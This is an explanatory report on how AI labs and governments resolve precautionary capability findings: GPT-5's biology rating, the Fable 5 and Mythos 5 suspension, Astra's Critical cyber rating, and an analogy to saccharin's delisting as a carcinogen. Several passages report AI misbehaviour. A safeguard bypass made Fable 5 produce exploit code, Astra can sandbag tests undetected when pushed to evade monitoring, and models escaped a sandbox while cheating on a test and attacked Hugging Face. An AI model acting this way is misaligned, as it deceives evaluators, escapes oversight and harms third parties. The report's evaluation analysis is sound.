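The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Critics accused the company of hype. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 does not belong in the table, because OpenAI described the model's writing fairly accurately and presented its worry as a precaution. Nobody knows whether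 the delay was unnecessary, since limited access may have prevented some misuse. Later models did make convincing fake text cheap to produce, so the worry was probably reasonable, though premature.

### How quickly findings about language models stop holding

Overstated claims of weakness can be as misleading as overstated claims of ability. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested how well 50 widely cited findings about language models had held up. They repeated each original set-up on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to estimate the strength of the effect at the end of September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if the estimate was a fifth or less of the effect in the original paper.

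| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% |
| Persists | 8 | 16% |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% |

In one of the original studies, from 2023, 55% of the works ChatGPT cited did not exist. Recent models rarely invent citations, though some still do. Most of the findings that no longer hold concerned similar failures, such as miscounting letters or overlooking facts in the middle of a long text. These outdated findings lasted about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Three findings strengthened: models favour their own work when they act as judges, fit their praise to what the user prefers, and choose "random" numbers unevenly.

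Queen and Zou chose well-known findings, many of them about weaknesses that developers had good reason to fix, so the percentages should not be applied to AI research in general. Even if the 50 findings were a random sample, the true share that had expired could be anywhere from about 31% to 58%. The verdicts also describe a trend across models, so a finding can count as expired even when the effect is still strong in a few of them.

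Evidence that models could not do something often became outdated, which matters for halts. A developer might argue that a threshold finding must be wrong because published studies show that language models fail at some necessary step. That argument is weak if the studies tested models from two years ago. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, gives an example from education. A paper that appeared in April 2026 reported that doctoral students consistently outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, but it had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Turner does not fault the experiment, and the paper acknowledges the limitation.

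*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, explains that an experimental result for a particular model can remain valid while a general statement such as "language models achieve 68%" goes out of date. A threshold finding is less likely to go out of date in this way, as long as the developer keeps the halted model unchanged.

If the developer has updated the model without announcing it, a clean retest may be weak evidence about the version evaluators originally flagged. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit of investment advice from five providers' models three times over 13 months. A model under the same name showed a significantly different pattern of bias a year later. Facchini measured bias rather than dangerous skills, but a capability retest could have the same problem. The authority should record which version it tested,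 and the developer should preserve a copy of it.

### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

The cases above cannot show what percentage of threshold findings are false. They are here because somebody noticed the mistakes, and nobody knows how many comparable claims people made in the same period. Four errors would be a rate of 10% among 40 claims but 0.1% among 4,000.

OpenAI's October release has a known total, and three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%. That rate may understate the errors, because OpenAI made those withdrawals within a day and readers may find more errors among the manuscripts that no computer has checked. The three also shared one error, so they are closer to a single mistake than to three. Even a perfect figure for mathematical proofs would not apply to a judgement about whether a model could attack a hardened network, because no computer can verify that judgement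 step by step.

It is also unclear whether threshold findings are wrong more or less often than public claims. A company's safety committee reviews a threshold finding more carefully than an employee reviews a social media post, and the company has a strong reason not to halt its own model by mistake. Both facts suggest that threshold findings are wrong less often. But findings made as a precaution would make false positives more common.

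To measure the true error rate, someone would have to list every threshold finding, including findings that a model had not crossed, and retest the models independently. The estimate would stay imprecise for years. If investigators checked five positive findings and confirmed all of them, the error rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. They would need to confirm 59 in a row to show that the rate was below 5%.

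## Three threshold findings of 2025 and 2026 and how each was resolved

Nobody keeps a public list of threshold findings, but three official decisions from 2025 and 2026 are documented most of the way from first evidence to outcome. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and reportedly lowered the rating within months. The US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and later lifted the order. OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and later confirmed it. None of the three is a documented correction of a false positive. The GPT-5 case may be one, but the evidence needed to tell is not public.

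### GPT-5's biology rating

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it treated the reasoning version as High in the biological and chemical category. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI did this as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the company's threshold for High. It had taken the same precaution a month earlier with ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out everyday tasks for its user. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported that safety researchers thought the tool might be able to help novices create biological threats.

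A High finding requires safeguards before release. OpenAI released GPT-5 with them in place, so the rating did not halt anything. If the rating was a mistake, the main downside was that the model refused some harmless questions.

Contamination probably doesn't explain GPT-5's scores, because several of the tests used unpublished material. For one of them, TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote up 52 laboratory procedures that they had used themselves, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions about realistic mistakes. OpenAI gave the questions to 12 other experts and set the indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%. GPT-5 scored highest of the models compared, but only one percentage point above the older o3.

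SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, also compared the two models, running each test ten times:

| Test | GPT-5 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 41.4% | 42.0% | 22.6% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 53.7% | 58.3% | 30.8% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.0% | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| World Class Biology | 47.6% | 44.1% | No figure |

SecureBio concluded that GPT-5 was broadly similar to o3. On a long virology design task, versions of the two models without the usual refusals scored 0.825 and 0.830.

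This makes the High rating hard to interpret, because OpenAI had released o3 in April 2025 with a rating below High. If the two models had about the same ability, then either o3 deserved a High rating too or GPT-5 did not need one. OpenAI may have become more cautious between April and August. That would be defensible, but the higher rating would then reflect a lower tolerance for risk more than a change in the models.

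The Wall Street Journal reported on July 25, 2026, that employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet OpenAI lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. This account of the report comes from The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

OpenAI's own publications do not easily fit this account. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), dated November 12, that it was "continuing to treat GPT-5.1 as High risk" in biology, as it had GPT-5 "at launch". It would be odd to lower GPT-5's rating while keeping a High rating for a slightly newer version with largely the same safeguards. OpenAI's page for the GPT-5 card (OpenAI, 2025) still carried the precautionary wording in September 2026.

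Several explanations would fit these facts, and public documents do not show which is correct. OpenAI may have lowered the rating after November 12. It may have changed an internal rating without changing the public one, or changed the rating of only some models in the GPT-5 family. The newspaper's sources may also have described some other decision, such as a relaxation of the safeguards, as a lower rating.

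They do not show OpenAI's reasons either. The Decoder's summary includes no explanation from the company for the downgrade, but it mentions that executives reportedly told staff that the models should not say "no" too often, in case they blocked health researchers. This concern is a good reason to make safeguards more precise, and under the lifting rule it raises the estimated loss from keeping the restrictions, but it does not change the probability that the model has the capability. If this concern was the main reason for the downgrade, OpenAI did not correct a finding.

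The critics rely mainly on what ChatGPT told its users. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, recounts the Journal's report that hundreds of people had asked about bioweapons and poisons since the summer of 2025 and that specialists later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". Some employees thought a person with high-school biology could follow those answers. OpenAI banned the users but did not alert the authorities. It told the Journal that it refers such cases to law enforcement when it considers the threat credible, and that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests.

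These conversations suggest that novices could get detailed help, which is what the threshold concerns, so they are some evidence against the view that the High rating was a mistake. But they do not show that GPT-5 had crossed the threshold. Most of the questions concerned poisons, whereas OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries. 이 (2026), in *챗GPT, 생물학 무기·독극물 제조법 술술…“고교 지식만 있어도 따라 한다”*, adds that not everyone who asked got such detailed answers, that the number who did is unknown, and that some users may only have been testing the system. The trial with 153 novices also showed that a convincing written answer does not guarantee success in a laboratory.

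That trial's null result is unlikely to explain the lower rating, because it came out in 2026, after the reported change. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that studies large-scale risks, worries about people who already know some biology and about organised groups that could use a model to work out why an experiment failed. The trial tested novices, so it provides little evidence about either group.

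The GPT-5 case is therefore best described as a precautionary finding that was later reportedly reversed, without explanation. Counting it as a corrected false positive would require knowing the date of the change, the model version it covered and the evidence that OpenAI's safety committee considered.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

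Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended access for everyone, which halted release but not training.

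Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with Amazon and the government and tried the same tasks on weaker models. Many of those models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

This was a quick and sensible way to test what the report showed. If models with no exceptional hacking ability can do everything in the report, the results would be just as likely whether or not the bypass unlocked Fable 5's most dangerous skills, so they should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

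This does not mean the estimate should be low. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and nearly all human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. The tests on weaker models showed that the Amazon researchers had not reached those abilities in the cases they reported, but did not rule out that someone would reach them by a similar method. Anthropic also did not publish how many attempts each weaker model needed, or whether it pointed them to the right part of the program, which would make a flaw much easier to find.

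Anthropic also had a large commercial interest in the result and had reached much the same conclusion before the review. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the company's June 12 statement called the bypass "narrow" and no more helpful to attackers than other public models. The tests were still useful, because anyone with the Amazon report and access to the weaker models could repeat them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

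The government said much less in public. According to the Center for AI Safety, the order reflected national security concerns about the models' cyber abilities, and the Amazon report reportedly prompted it. When the government lifted the order on June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. A letter from him reportedly recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. None of these statements addressed whether the June 12 decision had been a mistake.

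By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster reports of misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a common industry standard.

The return of Mythos 5 suggests that the government cared about who would use the models as well as what the bypass showed. On June 26, four days before lifting the controls, it approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. The tests on weaker models and the new filter on Fable 5 cannot explain that decision, because Mythos 5 was the less protected version and Anthropic described its abilities as exceptional. Officials most plausibly approved it because they trusted those users.

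The case therefore does not fit the definition of a false positive, because the underlying model did have the dangerous capability. The belief that the Amazon report showed a way for the public to reach that capability may have been wrong. Anthropic made a good case that the report did not show this, but the government never publicly accepted that argument, and the order ended after the company had added a safeguard and made commitments. On the public evidence, the case was resolved mainly by a remedy that the two sides agreed on while still describing the original danger differently.

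If the government had withdrawn the order as a mistake, Fable 5 could have returned with its original safeguards. Instead, it came back with a filter that Anthropic says flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so users are still affected even if the alarm was unjustified.

To avoid similar disputes, Anthropic is drafting a shared scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria:

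- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain the technique

A scale like this would have given the two sides an agreed way to settle their argument in June. But the first criterion would also have favoured Anthropic, since weaker models could do the same things. More seriously, its comparison with models already on sale gets more lenient as those models improve, so a bypass could count as minor only because another company had released something equally dangerous. An authority using the scale would also need a fixed limit on harmful abilities.

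### Astra and the question of contamination

OpenAI concluded on August 6, 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. It based this conclusion on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The company paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also planned to do more testing before any release and to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

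This was a partial halt to internal work. On August 18, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and testing had met the requirements, while a significant number of jobs were still waiting. It moved safety and alignment work to the secure environments first. A halt like this limits the damage from a false positive because each job can restart as soon as it is secure, even if nobody has settled what the model can do.

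The company had a strong reason to check for contamination. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of the company's main tests, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The flaws were already public, so the model might have learned about them, or even how to exploit them, during training.

OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. All of them had become public between June and August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release announcement, gives the results alongside those for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High:

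| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Original ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| 20 flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| SRE-Bench, a new test of reverse engineering | 88.0% | 55.9% |

Both models did far worse on the recent flaws. Part of the drop may be because the models remembered the older flaws, but the recent ones may also have been harder, and the published figures do not separate the two effects. Astra scored about 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original test and about seven times as high on the new one. The original score overstated how reliably Astra could build a working attack. It also obscured most of the difference between the two models, because Sol was already doing well and Astra could not score above 100%.

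The new test used only 20 flaws, so it cannot measure Astra's ability precisely, but it is good evidence that Astra was much more capable than Sol. The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of flaws, so OpenAI must have averaged over repeated attempts. As a rough check, suppose Astra had exploited 8 of the 20 flaws and Sol had exploited 1. Astra's true success rate could then be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, but two equally capable models would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. All 20 flaws were in one piece of software, so the result may not apply equally well to other targets.

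Two other findings are harder to attribute to memory. While working on the new test, Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported, so it could not have memorised them from public descriptions. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and in both it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

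The expert tests were necessary because even a clean score on ExploitBench, which starts with known flaws, would not have been enough. The first part of the Critical threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. A sceptic could object that one browser and one operating system are not many, but later tests by outsiders make this objection less important. In Irregular's challenges on real systems, Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. The UK's network test, despite its set-up error, supports the other part of the threshold.

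OpenAI could not safely have withdrawn its August finding just because Astra did badly on the new flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without detection when testers push it to evade monitoring. It does not report that Astra did this of its own accord in the capability tests.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with a Critical rating. It had trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and in tests designed to get around its safeguards, Astra's refusal rate was 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's advanced hacking skills and added automatic monitoring that can stop a suspicious task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this remedy is weaker because Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's.

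OpenAI confirmed the danger on the same day it announced that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Almost all of the delay therefore came from the precautionary finding, before anyone had established that the capability was real. If the September tests had cleared Astra, the company would have lost nearly as much time. The delay could still have been worthwhile, since the August evidence was strong and a mistaken release might have been very harmful.

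### The separate pause after the Hugging Face incident

Another pause began shortly before the Astra pause and is easily confused with it. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* explains that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model had escaped from an isolated test environment while trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

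After the incident, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, including some of Astra's training, for two weeks while it secured its research systems. It paused its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on August 28, when the new safety and security requirements were in place. On September 1, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The breach justified this two-week training pause regardless of Astra's rating, and the large run restarted four days before OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Estimates of the time lost to the Astra finding should therefore exclude the pause.

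### How the three decisions compare

| | GPT-5 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Nothing | Release | Some internal work, and release |
| Evidence at the start | High biology scores, no definitive evidence | Amazon's report of a bypass | Internal cyber tests and expert assessments |
| New evidence | None published | Weaker models reproduced the reported results | Attacks on recent and unknown flaws |
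| Who decided | OpenAI | US government | OpenAI |
| Time to outcome | A few months, reportedly | 18 days | 25 days to confirmation, 27 to release |
| What the decision-maker published | The High rating, but no lowering | Short statements without test results | Both findings, with test results |
| Outcome | Unclear | Mainly a remedy | Finding confirmed, then a remedy |

OpenAI announced its suspicion about Astra within a day, but the reported change to GPT-5's rating became public through a newspaper at least seven months after it happened. OpenAI does publish smaller corrections, such as its September 22 revision of Astra's scores on a health test, which it listed in the system card's change log and attributed to a misconfiguration. A change to a threshold finding deserves at least the same treatment. If companies announce findings promptly but reverse them quietly, corrections will look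 rarer in the public record than they are.

The decision-makers had different incentives. OpenAI had a commercial reason to lower GPT-5's rating, so outsiders should want to see its evidence. Its confirmation that Astra was Critical is more credible because the rating brought extra restrictions, although it also made the model look impressive. In the Fable case, the government made the final decision, but most of the public evidence came from the company that wanted the order lifted.

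Outside checks helped in all three cases but left some questions unanswered. Only SecureBio's tests show how little GPT-5 differed from o3. CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards but left Anthropic to describe CAISI's conclusions. In Astra's case, OpenAI began reporting the two previously unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that the flaws are real without relying on OpenAI's scores.

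The two cyber cases each took less than a month, partly because testers can tell quickly whether an attack works. They could give the same task to a weaker model or try Astra on flaws that had only just become public. Biology has no equally quick test of whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. The largest trial so far ran over the summer of 2025, and its results came out in 2026. A company that doubts a precautionary biology finding will therefore usually have to keep it for months or lower it on weaker evidence, which makes publishing that evidence even more important.

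## Saccharin's removal from the carcinogen lists

In 1981 the US government listed saccharin, an artificial sweetener, as a likely cause of cancer in people because it had caused bladder tumours in rats. It took saccharin off the list in 2000, after researchers had worked out why the rats developed tumours and concluded that people would not. The rat tests were sound, but the inference from rats to people was mistaken. The closest AI parallel is a threshold finding in which evaluators measure a model's test performance correctly but wrongly conclude that the model could carry out a real attack.

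### The rat studies

*Saccharin and Its Salts*, a 1999 review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), describes the main experiments. The important ones had a two-generation design, in which researchers fed young rats a diet containing saccharin, bred them, and raised the offspring on the same diet, so the second generation was exposed to saccharin from conception until death.

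In a 1974 study by the Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, the second generation had 20 males and 20 females at each dose. The researchers found seven bladder cancers, all in males whose diet was 5% saccharin. Critics could blame ortho-toluenesulfonamide, an impurity that the usual manufacturing process left in trace amounts, so Canadian government scientists gave some rats sodium saccharin free of the impurity and others the impurity alone. Eight of 45 second-generation males on pure sodium saccharin developed bladder cancer, compared with none of 42 controls. The impurity produced only a few benign bladder tumours, with no relation to the dose.

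The hypothesis that impurities in the saccharin caused the 1974 result was wrong. Anyone who had dismissed the result on those grounds would have rejected a real effect.

A much larger study, published in 1985, used 2,500 second-generation males to find out how the risk changed with the dose:

| Sodium saccharin in the diet | Males examined | Males with bladder cancer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 0 |
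| 1% | 658 | 1 (0.2%) |
| 3% | 472 | 4 (0.8%) |
| 4% | 189 | 8 (4.2%) |
| 5% | 120 | 11 (9.2%) |
| 6.25% | 120 | 8 (6.7%) |
| 7.5% | 118 | 19 (16%) |

A pathologist who re-examined the bladders found a significant increase in tumours only at 4% and above. Single-generation studies that started with rats several weeks old mostly found no bladder tumours, even at 5%.

A rat on the 5% diet consumes about 2,500 mg of saccharin per kilogram of body weight a day, over 5,000 times the average for American saccharin users in the early 1980s. But newspapers and comedians exaggerated the dose, and people came to believe that the rats had consumed the equivalent of ten thousand cans of diet drink a day. US rules allow up to 12 mg of saccharin per fluid ounce, or 144 mg in a 12-ounce can. At that strength, a 60 kg adult would need to drink about 1,000 cans a day to match the rats' dose per kilogram,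 and a 15 kg child about 260.

### The ban that Congress blocked

The Delaney clause, a 1958 amendment to US food law, bars the FDA from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. It has no exception for small doses or for tumours that only rats develop. After the Canadian results came out in 1977, the FDA proposed a partial ban on saccharin.

Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the US market, and dieters and people with diabetes objected strongly. Congress passed the Saccharin Study and Labeling Act, by 87 votes to 7 in the Senate and 375 to 23 in the House, and President Carter signed it on November 23, 1977. The act barred the government from restricting saccharin for 18 months, a period Congress later extended, and ordered more research. In the meantime, products containing saccharin had to carry a warning that it "has been determined to cause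 cancer in laboratory animals".

Members of Congress were already asking whether the rat tests applied to people, and they asked the Office of Technology Assessment, their own research agency, how well animal tests predict human cancer, how large the risk from saccharin might be, and what benefits people got from it. The Delaney clause did not let regulators consider the last two questions. In terms of the lifting rule, the clause sets the loss from a wrongful ban at zero, so almost any probability of harm justifies a ban.

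Congress let the finding from the rat studies stand but changed the consequence from a ban to a warning label, which would do much less harm if the finding was wrong. In 1981 the National Toxicology Program (NTP), which compiles the federal list of carcinogens, listed saccharin as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people. This category is weaker than "known" and roughly equivalent to a precautionary finding.

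### How sodium saccharin causes tumours in rats

Researchers spent much of the next two decades working out what happened in the rats' bladders. According to IARC, the most plausible explanation has four steps.

First, the rat eats a very large amount of sodium saccharin and passes most of it unchanged in its urine. Second, calcium phosphate precipitates in the urine. This requires urine with a pH of at least 6.5, plenty of calcium, phosphate and protein, and a high overall concentration of dissolved substances. Third, the precipitate kills cells on the surface of the bladder lining. Fourth, the lining grows back, and keeps regrowing because the injury continues. Cells can make mistakes whenever they copy their DNA, so after a lifetime of extra divisions a small percentage of the rats have tumours.

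The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers interrupted the process. In one, they first gave rats a known bladder carcinogen. Bladder cancer then developed in 12 of 39 rats on an ordinary diet and 38 of 39 on a diet containing 5% sodium saccharin. When the researchers added ammonium chloride, which makes urine more acidic, to the 5% saccharin diet, the saccharin's effect disappeared, and only 11 of 40 rats developed bladder cancer.

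Other experiments showed that saccharin itself was not the main problem. High doses of sodium ascorbate (a form of vitamin C), baking soda and table salt led to the same kind of precipitate and made the bladder lining grow. Saccharin in its acid form did not make the lining grow, although it reached the same concentration in the urine.

The explanation also accounts for the negative studies. About a third of cell divisions in a rat's bladder lining happen in the first six weeks of life, so a test that starts later misses the most sensitive period. Researchers checked this by freezing a patch of the bladder in young rats to force the lining to regrow. Eleven of the 36 rats that started on sodium saccharin immediately afterwards developed cancer, compared with 1 of 39 with the injury alone and none of 39 given saccharin alone.

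Male rats are more susceptible, probably partly because their urine contains large amounts of a protein that females barely excrete. In a strain that lacks this protein, sodium saccharin caused overgrowth of the bladder lining in 1 of 10 males, compared with 7 of 10 in an ordinary strain. Castrated males of the ordinary strain had only a tenth of the usual amount of the protein, yet 4 of 10 still had overgrowth, so the protein cannot fully explain the males' susceptibility.

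Human urine contains far less protein than rat urine and is usually much more dilute, so IARC did not expect the precipitate to form in people. IARC inferred this from chemistry, and its comparison of species lists the precipitate's formation in people as "not determined".

The monkey evidence is weaker than it sounds. Researchers gave 20 monkeys sodium saccharin from shortly after birth for up to 23 years, and none had bladder tumours, but the dose was 25 mg per kilogram, a hundredth of the dose that rats on the 5% diet consumed. Even at the monkeys' dose, finding no tumours in 20 animals is compatible with a true tumour rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level.

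### Studies of people

Most of the human studies asked people with bladder cancer and people without it about their use of sweeteners. An odds ratio of 1 means that use was equally common in both groups, and a higher figure means that it was more common among the patients. IARC reviewed many studies of this kind, including these, which drew their comparison groups from the general population:

| Study | Odds ratio for men | Odds ratio for women |
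|---|---|---|
| Canada, 1977 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Boston, 1980 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Ten areas of the United States, 1980 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Manchester, 1982 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nagoya, 1982 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Copenhagen, 1983 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Canada, 1988 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The first Canadian study came out the same year as the FDA's proposal and seemed to support it, at least for men, but later studies did not. The largest, in ten areas of the United States, interviewed 3,000 patients and nearly 5,800 other people and found essentially no difference overall.

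The results for heavy users were less reassuring. In the first Canadian study, men who had taken more than 2,500 tablets a year for over three years had 5.3 times the risk of non-users, but this figure comes from ten patients and two controls. In the American study, heavy users had an odds ratio of 1.5 (confidence interval 1.0 to 2.1). Among non-smoking women with no exposure to bladder carcinogens at work, those who had used table-top sweeteners at least twice a day for ten years or more had an odds ratio of 2.7, based on 16 patients.

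Some of these results are probably due to chance, because the researchers checked so many subgroups. The 1988 Canadian study calculated 34 odds ratios, and one had a confidence interval that excluded 1. One or two such results would be expected even if there were no real effects.

The studies had other weaknesses. People had to remember what they had eaten years earlier, many patients were too ill to take part, and some questionnaires did not distinguish saccharin from other sweeteners. Researchers in Denmark avoided relying on memory by comparing people born during the wartime sugar shortage, when saccharin use was four to five times as high, with people born ten years earlier. They found no increase in bladder cancer, but they followed people only to age 34, and bladder cancer is rare before then.

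Together, these studies show that a large risk to ordinary users is very unlikely. They cannot exclude a small risk to the heaviest users, and they would not have been enough on their own to clear saccharin.

### The votes and the delisting

The NTP could not easily have reversed its finding before 1996. That year the US health department changed the listing criteria so that reviewers could consider how a substance causes cancer as well as whether it does so in standard rodent tests. It also created a way to petition for a substance's removal, and the Calorie Control Council, a group supported by the diet-food industry, petitioned to have saccharin removed.

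Three groups voted on whether to remove saccharin from the U.S. list of carcinogens, according to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences' *Panel Recommends that Saccharin Remain on U.S. List of Carcinogens* (1997). A committee of the institute's scientists voted for removal 7 to 3, as did a working group from several federal agencies, 6 to 2. On October 31, 1997, a panel of outside advisers held the first public review and voted 4 to 3 to keep saccharin on the list. Across the three groups, 16 votes were for removal and 9 against.

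The advisers' vote was only a recommendation to the NTP's director, who advised the health secretary. IARC had long classed saccharin as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but in the meantime its own 1999 review moved saccharin to Group 3, "not classifiable", because the way the tumours arose in rats was "not relevant to humans".

The NTP published its new list in May 2000 without saccharin. A spokesman for the institute that oversees the list told Salon that people were unlikely to develop the same tumours as rats because human and rat urine were too different (*Feds drop saccharin from the list of cancer-causing chemicals*, 2000). Removal was unusual, and 218 substances remained on the new list. Congress repealed the warning label requirement in December 2000, 23 years after imposing it.

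Other authorities had relied on the same finding, and each had to reverse its own decision. California had listed sodium saccharin after a review by its experts in 1987. After the IARC and NTP decisions, the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) asked a committee to reconsider the listing, and California removed it in April 2001. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took until December 17, 2010 to remove saccharin from its hazardous substance list, again after a petition from the Calorie Control Council. EPA's *Saccharin Removed from CERCLA Hazardous Substance List* explains that the agency had listed it in 1985 solely because it might cause cancer in people.

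The EPA received no comments opposing the removal, according to the trade magazine Quality Assurance & Food Safety, so nobody seems to have been defending the listing by then. Yet it had stayed in place for ten years after the NTP withdrew the finding behind it. An authority that withdraws an AI threshold finding should therefore tell every other body that relied on it, and those bodies should have a deadline for reviewing their own decisions.

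The correction also became less precise as it spread. According to the same magazine, IARC and the NTP had concluded that saccharin "is not a potential human carcinogen". IARC had concluded only that it could not classify saccharin. It still considered the evidence that sodium saccharin causes cancer in animals sufficient, so the warning on the label was still literally true when Congress repealed it.

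### Why failed repetitions were not enough

Researchers had many negative results long before 1999. Studies of mice, hamsters and guinea pigs had found no bladder tumours, and neither had most one-generation rat studies. By 1987 most of the human studies had appeared, and IARC (1987) called the evidence of a risk to users inconsistent but kept saccharin in the "possibly carcinogenic" group.

This was reasonable, because none of the negative results explained the positive ones. Sodium saccharin had produced bladder tumours in male rats in four two-generation studies, so the tumours were not a chance finding. A negative study with a different design or species might have missed the effect.

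In 1999, IARC set five conditions for disregarding bladder tumours of this kind in rats:

- the precipitate forms under the conditions in which the rats get cancer
- preventing the precipitate also prevents the overgrowth of the bladder lining
- the substance does not damage genes
- it causes no tumours elsewhere in the body in animals
- studies of people show either that the precipitate does not form or that cancer is no more common among users

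IARC judged that sodium saccharin met all five conditions, but it was lenient on two of them. Some tests had found genetic damage, including three of seven studies that looked for lethal mutations in the offspring of treated mice. IARC suggested that impurities or very high salt concentrations might explain many of these results, but acknowledged that salt could not readily explain the results in live mice. For the last condition, it relied on human studies that it described elsewhere in the review as inadequate.

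The conditions are still a good model for reviewing a threshold finding. Suppose a company says its model scored high on a hacking test because the questions had leaked. Replacing the leaked questions with new ones of the same difficulty, and changing nothing else, is equivalent to making the rats' urine acidic. If the company is right, the score should fall sharply. Training a weak model on the leaked questions is equivalent to feeding rats table salt, and the weak model's score should rise to a similar level as the original high score. The company should also explain why its own model would have no such advantage against a real target.

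An explanation of this kind can be more useful than another negative test, because it lets reviewers discard the original positive result instead of having to outweigh it with other evidence. A partial explanation is less useful. For example, memorised software flaws may have raised Astra's first test score, but they could not account for all of it.

However, reviewers should not demand a causal explanation in every case. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag some harmless models by chance, with no hidden cause to find. The first step should be to repeat the original test exactly. If the positive result goes away, chance may be a good enough explanation. If it comes back, as it did with saccharin, the company should have to show what is producing it.

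### The dissenters

The advisers who voted in 1997 to keep saccharin on the list had two main reasons, according to the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences. Several were surprised that the rats' doses were less extreme than they had supposed, especially compared with what children might consume. Some also accepted that rats might handle saccharin differently, but were unwilling to conclude that it had no effect in people. A consultant from the National Cancer Institute told them that nobody thought saccharin was a major cause of bladder cancer, but that some human studies had "troubling subgroup" results.

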